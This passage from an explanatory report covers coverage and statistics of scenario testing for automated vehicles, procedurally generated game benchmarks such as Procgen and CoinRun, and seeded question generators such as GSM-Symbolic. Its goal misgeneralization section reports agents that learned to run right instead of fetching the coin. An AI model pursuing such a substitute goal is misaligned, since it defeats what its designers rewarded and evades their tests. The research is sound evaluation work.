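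In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is not yet final. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on July 28 and will treat it as adopted unless countries object within six months of the official notice.

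Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* summarizes Regulation No. 185's requirements for test scenarios. The manufacturer must describe how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including those where the system has to initiate a fallback response. It must also use suitable techniques to explore the range of parameters. Foretellix concludes that manufacturers need coverage measures and targets as well as a count of tests. Foretellix sells tools that measure coverage, so it has a commercial interest in this reading.

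The rules leave manufacturers considerable room to decide how much coverage is enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains that the technical regulation requires a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), monitoring after the vehicles go into use, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

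The European Commission adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. The rules set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with those scenarios.

### Buckets, combinations and probability

If a tester describes traffic with ten factors, such as weather, road type and the speed of the car ahead, and each factor has four possible values, there are 40 single values and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of all ten factors. There are 45 ways to choose two factors, each with 16 combinations of values, which gives 720 pairs of values. There are 210 ways to choose four factors, each with 256 combinations, which gives 53,760 four-way combinations.

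If each factor has four values, four tests are enough to reach every value. The first test gives every factor its first value, the second gives every factor its second value, and so on. A checklist of individual values would then show 100% coverage, but the tests would have reached only a quarter of the possible pairs of values from different factors.

With 100 tests drawn uniformly at random, each pair has a 1/16 chance of appearing in any one test. The chance that all 100 tests miss it is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%, so on average about one of the 720 pairs is missing. A four-way combination has only a 1/256 chance of appearing in each test. The chance that all 100 tests miss it is (255/256)¹⁰⁰, so on average about 68% of the four-way combinations are missing.

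Uniform sampling makes a blizzard as likely as a clear day. Suppose instead that on real roads each factor independently takes its usual value with probability 70% and each of its other three values with probability 10%. The table compares the three sets of tests, with averages for the random ones. Its last row uses the real-road distribution.

| Reached | Total | 4 matched tests | 100 uniform tests | 100 realistic tests |
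|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Pairs | 720 | 180 | 719 | 572 |
| Four-way combinations | 53,760 | 840 | 17,400 | 8,800 |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 4 | 100 | 95 |
| Probability of the full combinations reached | 100% | 2.8% | 0.01% | 8% |

The realistic tests cover about 800 times as much probability as the uniform tests but miss about 148 pairs instead of one. The four matched tests also cover more probability than the uniform tests if the first one combines all the usual values. Realistic tests therefore suit acceptance testing, while tests aimed at combinations suit debug testing.

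Testing combinations works well if most faults depend on only a few factors. If a pair of values always makes the car fail, any test with that pair will reveal the fault. A fault that needs four unusual values at once would affect one real trip in 10,000 but one uniform test in 256. Uniform tests therefore find it faster, and importance sampling can convert their results into a failure rate for real roads.

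A tester can also choose combinations deliberately. Covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests, and covering all four-way combinations takes at least 256. Uniform random testing takes about 2,800 tests before the average number of missing four-way combinations falls below one. As with a search for crashes, the share of deliberately chosen tests that fail does not estimate the system's failure rate.

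### Estimating the probability of what the tests have missed

In practice nobody knows the full list of situations on real roads, so the tester can't calculate the probability of those she has missed. She can estimate it from those she has seen only once. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If she draws n instances and f₁ categories appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next instance belongs to a new category is

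f₁/n.

If we set aside each instance in turn, its category is missing from the rest exactly when that category appears only once in the whole sample. The share of instances whose category appears only once therefore estimates how often the next instance would belong to a category not yet in the sample.

A category with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all categories and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the expected total probability of the categories still missing after n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore one draw behind on average.

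In the ten-factor example, a set of 100 realistic tests contains on average about 92 full combinations that appear only once. The estimate is therefore that the tests have not reached 92% of the probability, which matches the 8% reached in the table. The tester would get this estimate without knowing any of the probabilities.

Suppose engineers sort 1,000 randomly chosen cut-ins from road recordings into types, and 12 types appear only once. They would estimate that 1.2% of future cut-ins belong to a type they haven't seen. Because so few types appear only once, the estimate could easily be off by half a percentage point. Even if the car handled every known type perfectly, it could still fail in about 1.2% of cut-ins, so this sample is far too small to support a claim about rare crashes.

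De Gelder and colleagues mention a measure by Hauer and colleagues (2019) that estimates how many types of scenario the tests have missed. This count doesn't reflect how often each missed type occurs. Fifty missing types that each occur once in a billion trips matter less than one that occurs every week.

The Good-Turing estimate works only for independent draws from the distribution of interest. If a tool keeps choosing tests to fill empty buckets, the number of types seen exactly once reflects those choices instead of real traffic. Treating neighboring moments of one recorded drive as separate draws can also distort the estimate, because a rare type that lasts ten seconds will appear in many of them and no longer count as seen once.

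### Reusing results from simpler scenarios

If a drive has five parts and each can be one of four kinds of road, there are 1,024 possible routes, and simulating each route separately would repeat much of the same work. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car on each kind of road separately and uses the results to estimate how it would do on whole routes. Statistical model checking means estimating from repeated simulations how likely a system is to satisfy a formal rule.

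The method has to keep track of what happened earlier on the route. Suppose the rule allows at most one near-stop in total across a straight road and an intersection. On the road, the car makes no near-stops in 90% of runs, one in 8% and more than one in 2%. At the intersection, the figures are 70%, 25% and 5%. The car follows the rule if it makes no near-stops on the road and at most one at the intersection, or one on the road and none at the intersection. The probability is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.70, or about 91%.

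This calculation assumes that the car arrives at the intersection in the same way as in the separate intersection runs, but it may arrive faster or at a different angle. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to intersection runs that start the way the road runs end. They estimate how common each starting state is by smoothing the recorded states into a continuous distribution. The method also assumes that the car's next action depends only on its current state.

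For a route that picks one of several parts at random, they average the results for the parts. For a route that visits several parts in random order, they average over the possible orders.

They tested the method in the MetaDrive simulator with straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts. They paired each of seven routes with each of four rules, making 28 pairs. For each pair, they compared the method's estimate with the result of simulating the whole route 1,000 times. The table shows four of the pairs.

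| Route and rule | Whole route simulated | Estimated from parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve: never stay slow for more than three steps | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 |
| Straight, intersection: never stay slow for more than three steps | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.032 |
| Straight, then one of three parts: go fast, slow and fast again | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
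| Straight, then three parts in random order: steer hard for three steps in a row | 0.310 | 0.426 | 0.116 |

Across all 28 pairs, the average difference was 0.039 and the median was 0.033. Two independent estimates from 1,000 simulations each would typically differ by less than 0.02, so part of the error comes from the method itself. The largest difference, 0.116, arose because each part of a whole route begins in the state where the previous part ended, while the separate simulations began from their own starting states. Reweighting works only where the two sets of states overlap. Pomalapally and colleagues recommend varying the starting speeds and angles widely to increase the overlap.

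An error of 0.03 is small for a probability of 0.7 but not for a rare event. In the third row of the table, the method's estimate is about three times the simulated value. The method would not be accurate enough to estimate the 2% failure rate at GoMentum, let alone the rate of crashes in ordinary traffic.

The new method saves time mainly through reuse, when many routes share the same parts. In a second test, each method had 15 minutes to generate simulations, and the new method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as whole-route simulation. Its estimates differed from its own earlier results by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for whole-route simulation. A smaller difference means that the estimates settled faster, but they could still have settled on a wrong answer. When both methods had the same total computing time for a route, they were practically tied.

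*ScenicProver* divides up the car instead of the route. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that uses the median of the distances measured by a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee.

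When both guarantees hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate regardless of the camera's reading. An engineer can prove this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so she can skip testing those conditions and use all her tests for narrow vehicles and bad weather.

Suppose the guaranteed conditions make up 80% of the distribution. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure in the other 20% show that the distance reading probably fails in less than 1% of those cases, or 0.2% overall. The same 300 tests spread over the whole distribution would show only that it probably fails in less than 1% of cases overall. *ScenicProver* obtained stronger guarantees for both the braking system and a drone than whole-system tests did with the same amount of computation. These guarantees also depend on the sensor manufacturers' claims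 being correct.

Dividing up the car also saves work after a change. If the manufacturer retrains the camera's software, engineers only have to repeat the tests that involve the camera and can keep the results for the brakes.

### Factors that nobody declared

A common objection to coverage scores is that they depend on the factors someone thought to list. Suppose the car fails when a low sun shines past a truck, but the sun's position isn't one of the ten factors. If the simulator always places the sun overhead, even testing all 1,048,576 combinations won't reveal the failure.

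One reply is to look for missing categories in driving data. De Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of the moments in the motorway recordings belonged to at least one of their 10 categories. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle or no other vehicle did anything that matched a category. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would bring the share to 100%.

They acknowledge that a very broad category, such as "driving on a motorway", would also give 100% coverage while missing what matters. They also distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the recordings contain all the relevant details. If the recordings don't show where the sun was, searching them won't reveal that its position matters. The Good-Turing estimate has the same limit, because it counts only categories that the labels can distinguish.

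Random variation can expose some undeclared factors. If the scenario program draws the time of day at random, some tests will have a low sun even though there is no bucket for it. ASAM describes how an engineer might find a bug through random generation, recognize a kind of situation missing from the test plan, and write an abstract scenario to produce more cases like it.

Outsiders can also add scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to let approval authorities identify situations missing from a manufacturer's tests, including those at or beyond the edges of the ODD, and request more evidence about them. This helps if the authority thinks of something the manufacturer missed, but both may overlook the same situations.

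After the cars are in use, engineers can update the scenarios using reports from the road. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a guide from the French transport ministry, stresses this step. If the reports reveal the problem with the low sun, the engineers can add the sun's position as an eleventh factor with four values, which raises the number of pairs from 720 to 880. If the 100 uniform tests all had the sun overhead, their pair coverage falls from 99.8% to 86%, leaving about 121 pairs to test.

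## Procgen and CoinRun, games that generate a new level for every test

Engineers who test cars can only estimate how often the sun is low or another car suddenly cuts in on real roads. In a computer game that generates its own levels, the program determines how often each situation occurs. Researchers can therefore train an agent on levels from a known distribution and test it on new levels from exactly the same distribution.

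These agents learn by reinforcement learning, earning a reward when they succeed at a game. For years, researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels used for training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that such tests give little insight into how an agent handles anything new. They built CoinRun, a game in which a program lays out every level (procedural generation).

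### From a seed to a level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of the level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. The level ends when the player gets the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps.

The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

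In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the idea to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Researchers train an agent on a limited set of levels, then test it on the full distribution. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this method, training agents on levels 0 to 199 of each game and testing them on an unlimited supply of levels from 200 onward.

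The probabilities of different levels aren't based on any real use. Cobbe and colleagues kept the mix of difficulties in CoinRun because easy levels help an agent learn to play hard ones. Procgen's maze game picks the maze size uniformly between 3×3 and 25×25, so small mazes are as common as large ones. A generator that picked uniformly from all possible mazes would produce almost only the largest, because there are far more of them. The same agent would probably fail more often with the second generator, but neither failure rate is more correct.

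### Agents that memorize their training levels

In the main CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. All the agents got the same amount of training. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and measured each result over 10,000 plays. The table gives averages for the better of the two neural networks they compared in this experiment.

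| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

A developer who tested the first agent only on its 100 training levels would have reported a failure rate of 0.6%, but the agent failed on a third of new levels, even though they came from the same generator. It had partly memorized its training levels, which is known as overfitting.

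Ten thousand test levels are about 0.0002% of the possible seeds, but they are enough to estimate one agent's failure rate to within about a percentage point. Testing one agent can't show how well the same training method will work in another run. Across the five runs with 1,000 training levels, the share of new levels solved had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the random choice of test levels would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. To compare two training methods, researchers therefore need to train more agents, and testing each agent on more levels hardly helps.

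The Procgen experiments used training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost all games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In many games, agents with more training levels also did better on the training levels, although they had more to memorize. The researchers attribute this to larger sets containing more easy levels, where an agent can learn skills that help on harder ones.

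They also tried training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in the Atari games many researchers used as a benchmark. An agent always began on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded and started over when it failed. Agents rarely got past the 20th level. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to make real progress, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the distribution of levels.

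Re-estimation revealed this problem, but replay would not have, because the agents could play the same opening levels well every time. A fixed test set has the same weakness as replay whenever an agent has practiced on it, including when test items leak into a language model's training data.

### Impossible levels and lucky agents

Cobbe and colleagues don't guarantee that every Procgen level can be finished, but they designed the games to avoid impossible levels and believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable.

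The impossible levels hardly matter when agents fail on a third of the tests, but they make rare failures hard to measure. Suppose exactly 1% of levels are impossible. An agent that fails on 0.1% of the solvable levels then has an overall failure rate of about 1.1%, and an agent that fails on 0.2% of them has a rate of about 1.2%. Distinguishing the two rates at the usual 95% confidence would take nearly 90,000 levels per agent. If both agents play the same seeds, about 12,000 levels are enough, because both fail the same impossible levels.

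Leaving out every level that no agent has solved would also remove the hardest solvable ones and make the agents look better than they are. A generator that can't produce impossible levels is safer, and *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses one. This is especially important in that paper because it scores each agent by its worst result over several seeds. If 1% of levels were impossible, an agent tested on ten levels would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one impossible level, which would then determine its score.

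At the other end of the scale, an agent can succeed by luck. Procgen's scoring allows for this by converting each raw score R to

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is roughly the best achievable score and R_min is the score of an agent trained without being able to see the game. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, such a blind agent gets the coin in about half of the levels. An agent that gets it in 60% therefore has a normalized score of only 0.2.

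*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with one that presses buttons at random on the same levels. In Heist, a game about collecting keys to reach a gem, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps solved about 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones. The random agent solved about 32% of the new levels, so the trained agents did no better than chance on them. Without this comparison, their 30% could look like partial success.

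An agent's score also depends on how it chooses its moves. A trained network gives each possible move a probability, and the tester can either draw a move at random from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 points on new levels with random draws, about five times the random agent's 1.17. The same networks averaged 0.60, worse than the random agent, when they always took the most likely move. Keshari also examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and nine of those drew moves at random without explicitly setting this option.

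A seed determines each Procgen level, but the levels used in a test are drawn at random unless the tester sets another seed. Keshari compared two network designs on three different draws of new Heist levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two researchers testing the same trained agents could have disagreed about whether the difference was real. To let others replay a Procgen result, a researcher has to publish the agent, the seed for choosing levels and the rule for choosing moves.

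### The coin that never moved

The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right of the level, so an agent can earn the reward by learning either to get the coin or to go right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested which behavior agents learn.

The original generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end succeed and fail on the same levels. Testing on more of these levels can't show which of the two an agent is doing. If an agent passed 10,000 tests in a row, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03%. That bound would be sound for levels with the coin at the end, but it wouldn't apply to levels with the coin elsewhere, which are outside the distribution's support.

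Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps. They then changed the generator to put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran skillfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

They called this goal misgeneralization: an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded in training. They distinguished it from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

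An agent can also run into the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%. Over so many levels, a difference of 3.6 points is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw it run past a coin and keep jumping against the wall at the end of the level.

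The agent could also have learned to go to this wall instead of to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was going right. Levels from the original generator couldn't have distinguished these two goals either. The researchers had to think of each possible goal and then change the game to test for it.

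They ran a similar test with shape and color. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training levels had given it no reason to prefer color over shape, since the goal had always been both yellow and a line.

#### How many moved coins are enough

Moving the coin in some training levels can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a different paper with a similar title, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level, so the training levels didn't have to include every coin position.

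An agent may learn a simpler substitute for the intended goal even when the two lead to different behavior in a small share of its training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in three maze games they built for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With ordinary random sampling, agents kept learning the substitute until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. If the share is only 1% and scores run from 0 to 1, pursuing the substitute lowers an agent's average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score may therefore never correct the agent's goal.

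A tester can miss the problem for the same reason. Suppose 1% of the test levels have a moved coin and the agent fails on 41% of those, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test. This adds only about 0.4 percentage points to its failure rate, less than if 1% of the levels were impossible. The tester would see the problem if she reported the moved-coin levels separately, but she could do that only if she already suspected that the coin's position mattered.

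Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's own. An impossible level has zero regret because no agent could do better on it. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese, usually in one corner, all of these methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. When none of the original levels separated the two goals, training worked only if the method could edit levels to create some that did. Like the searches for car crashes, these methods don't give a failure rate for the original distribution.

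### New levels and new games

Testing on new levels shows whether an agent has learned more than its training levels, but the agent may still have learned patterns specific to the generator. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels kept agents from overfitting to individual levels but could lead them to overfit to the distribution of levels. Testing for this requires levels from a different generator or, for the most demanding test, a different game.

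The organizers of a Procgen competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference created four new games, Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone, and kept them secret from the participants. Participants submitted training code instead of finished agents. For each game, the organizers used the code to train a new agent for 8 million steps and tested it on 1,000 random levels (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*).

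The secret games tested whether a training method worked on games its creators hadn't tuned it for. Each agent trained on a secret game before being tested on it, so the results don't show how an agent trained on one game would play another.

The final round had two parts, one with 200 training levels per game and one with an unlimited number. The table gives normalized scores averaged over all 20 games.

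| Entry | 200 training levels | Rank | Unlimited levels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 | 1 | 0.768 | 1 |
| MSRL | 0.529 | 2 | 0.670 | 7 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 8 | 0.734 | 2 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.200 | 11 | 0.370 | 11 |

The best method for learning a game from unlimited levels was also the best with only 200, but the other ranks changed a lot. Differences in code may explain some of the changes, since participants could submit different versions for the two parts. The scores are also somewhat higher than a typical run's, because the organizers ran each entry three times and kept the best result.

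The four secret games made up half of the score in the previous round but only a fifth of it in the final, so a method could win the final mainly by doing well on the public games. Even a separate average for the secret games would be weak evidence about new games in general. The 1,000 test levels make the score for each game precise, but there are still only four games. If they were a random sample of possible games, the standard error of their average would be half the standard deviation between games, however many levels the organizers used. But the organizers created them for the competition and didn't sample them from any stated distribution.

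### What newer benchmarks have added

The Procgen agents from 2018 to 2021 were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so we can infer little from their scores about what AI agents can do in 2026. Newer benchmarks also use generated games to test language models, and they vary other things besides the layout of a level.

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 kinds of generated puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Humans, language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning can attempt the same instances, as pictures or as text. Every task has a hand-coded solver, and scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the solver gets 1. A level that neither the solver nor an agent can finish therefore does not lower the agent's score as it would in a plain count of failures. The solvers aren't perfect, so an agent can score above 1.

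GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.309 without any training on the tasks. Reinforcement learning agents, each trained on a single task and difficulty, scored 0.287. The best result, 0.447, came from a small open language model that Berseth and colleagues trained on examples of the solvers' play. They did not test the strongest language models of 2026, so these scores don't show how difficult the puzzles are for AI in general.

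Agentick uses the same 25 test seeds for each task and difficulty, so every agent faces the same 3,700 instances. This makes results easy to compare and replay, but it also turns the scenario program back into a fixed test set. An agent that passes all 25 instances of a task at one difficulty could still fail on up to about 11% of new ones, at 95% confidence. The generator is public, so testers can draw more seeds to estimate the failure rate more precisely.

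*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives language-model agents games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Ten of the games repeat the same instance, while ten others change the visible situation but keep the rule. An agent can improve at the first ten by remembering which moves worked, but to improve at the others it has to learn something that carries over to new situations. The outcomes are deterministic, so researchers can replay an agent's moves and see where it went wrong.

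*GTAGym* (2026) also generates instances, from the commercial game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It takes objectives from the game's main story, automatically checks whether an agent has achieved them, and creates variations of them for reinforcement learning.

Some researchers now generate a game's rules, not just its levels. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes changing a game's logic from generating another level under fixed rules. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests game-playing algorithms on games created from written rules and on established games not used to develop the algorithms.

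A program that generates whole games could make up for the small number of secret games in the 2020 competition. With 100 games drawn independently, the standard error of the average score would be a tenth of the standard deviation between games, compared with half for four games. But if every game the program could generate rewarded the player for reaching the right-hand side, even 100 new games couldn't show whether an agent had learned to follow each game's rules or just to go right.

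## Seeded generators of questions and tool environments for language models

Cobbe and colleagues chose which Procgen levels an agent practiced on, so they could test it on levels it had never seen. People who test language models seldom have that control. A model learns from much of the public internet, which contains many benchmarks along with their answers. When test material gets into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill.

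One remedy is to generate new material for every test. The simplest generators change the names and numbers in an existing question. More elaborate ones create a dataset and its grading criteria, or a set of software tools for an agent to use.

### Turning one word problem into fifty

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems. In one, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the task is to find the number of balls. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates. It replaces the numbers, names, foods and currencies with variables, and gives each number a range, such as 5 to 100 building blocks. It also adds conditions that keep each problem solvable, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program then picks the values, fills in the text and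 works out the answer, so each template is a small scenario program and each finished question is an instance.

The researchers drew 50 instances from each of 100 templates, for a total of 5,000 questions. They divided these into 50 sets, each with one instance of every template, and tested 25 models. They also checked ten random instances of each template by hand.

Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was high compared with the model's scores on the variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesized that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data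 instead of reasoning logically.

### How much spread to expect

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that the spread in a model's scores across question sets is unsurprising. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and the questions are independent, its score on sets of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be almost 20 points apart. Llama3-8B, which scored about 75%, had a narrower range, from about 69% to 81%.

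The spread of scores across the 50 sets was smaller than independent questions would produce because every set contained the same 100 templates. A template that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the differences between sets. The sets therefore show how much scores vary with new numbers in the same problems, but not how much they would vary with new problems.

### Many instances of few templates

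Suppose a tester picks K templates at random and draws m instances of each. If p_t is the model's success probability on template t, the variance of its overall score is

Var(p_t)/K + E[p_t(1 − p_t)]/(Km).

The first term comes from the choice of templates and the second from the choice of numbers and names. Generating more instances from each template shrinks only the second term.

For Llama3-8B, a range of 12 points over 50 sets suggests a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between sets. That gives an E[p_t(1 − p_t)] of about 0.071 and a Var(p_t) of about 0.116. These rough values show how much the error depends on what the score should describe.

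| Purpose of the 5,000 answers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Predict the score on new instances of the same 100 templates | 0.4 points |
| None in particular (formula for 5,000 independent questions) | 0.6 points |
| Predict the score on new templates of the same kind | 3.4 points |

The 5,000 questions give about as precise an estimate of performance on new templates as 160 independent questions would. The same values imply that the standard error for ten instances of each of ten templates would be about 2.6 times the naive one. This is close to the result in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, where the measured spread was 2.7 times the naive error.

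A tester can calculate a standard error that applies to new templates by averaging the results within each template and treating those averages as the data. Suppose a model gets 50 instances of each of ten templates. It solves six templates every time, two half the time and two never, for a score of 70%. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2 points. The ten template averages have a standard deviation of 42 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 13 points. Another 50 instances of each template would barely change the 13-point error, while ten more templates with similar results would reduce it to about 9 points.

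The cluster bootstrap is a more flexible method. The tester draws ten times at random from the ten templates, allowing repeats, keeps all the instances for each draw, and recalculates the score. She repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as a confidence interval. Resampling single answers would again wrongly treat the 500 answers as independent.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks can add further variation. Buran and Čadek model this by giving each task its own difficulty and adding one parameter for how much more the results vary than they would by chance alone.

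### Did new numbers make the models worse?

ICLR Blogposts tested the 25 models individually. Three did significantly worse on the variants than on the original questions, and one did significantly better. Tests on groups of seven models gave weak evidence of a general decline. The single-model tests treated the originals and variants as unrelated samples, although both come from the same templates. Comparing results within each template removes much of the noise.

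Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did this for 20 of the models. They gave each template its own difficulty and resampled the templates 2,000 times. Eight models showed a significant change. If nothing had changed, we would expect about one in 20 to cross the threshold by chance, so the effect is probably real for some of them.

Besides contamination, the drop could come from larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder. In the published template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. The original values are 62 and 14, so the template can't generate the original question. For Phi-3.5-mini, ICLR Blogposts estimates an 82.1% chance of getting all the arithmetic in this template right, compared with 86.6% if the ranges were closer to the original values. That 4.5-point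 difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, but the other 99 templates may not behave the same way.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the variants were larger overall. Adjusting for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight models. When they asked models to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. A test for contamination has to draw its new questions from the same distribution as the old ones, but this generator had also changed the distribution.

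### Irrelevant details and newer models

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added details that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Scores fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, drops too large to be chance.

Ambiguous questions may explain most of these drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retested GPT-4o and added the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant details, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of which were usable. Scores on these fell much as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 judged the added detail truly irrelevant in only 117 of them, and on those the drop was at most 2 points and not statistically significant for any of the three models. Because this was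 true even of GPT-4o, the smaller drop came from the choice of questions rather than from newer models.

The detail that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season is ambiguous, because a reader might reasonably wonder whether to use that weight. In such cases the model's answer may be sensible, and the mistake is assuming that the correct answer stayed the same when the text changed.

The filter could remove real failures if a language model labels a detail ambiguous because it misleads language models. Filtering with a second model, Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop disappeared among those questions too, but human readers would be a more independent check.

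### Generators with a difficulty setting

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 generators of problems in algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas. Each generator comes with a program that checks the answers. A tester can set the difficulty by choosing, for example, the number of points in a graph or the length of a word.

The settings strongly affect the results. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 63.5% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 59.5%. Moving from easy to hard settings lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 71.9% on code and 33.8% on graphs. Both models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Neither setting is more correct, as with the sizes of Procgen's mazes, so reports of a Reasoning Gym failure rate should state the settings used.

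New seeds protect against memorization only if the generator can produce many more distinct instances than the model has practiced on. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generated problems remove worries about memorization because no two instances are identical, but that can't hold for every task. There are only 26³ = 17,576 strings of three letters, and far fewer three-letter words, so a model that practices spelling such words backward will soon have seen them all.

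### Generating the data and the grading together

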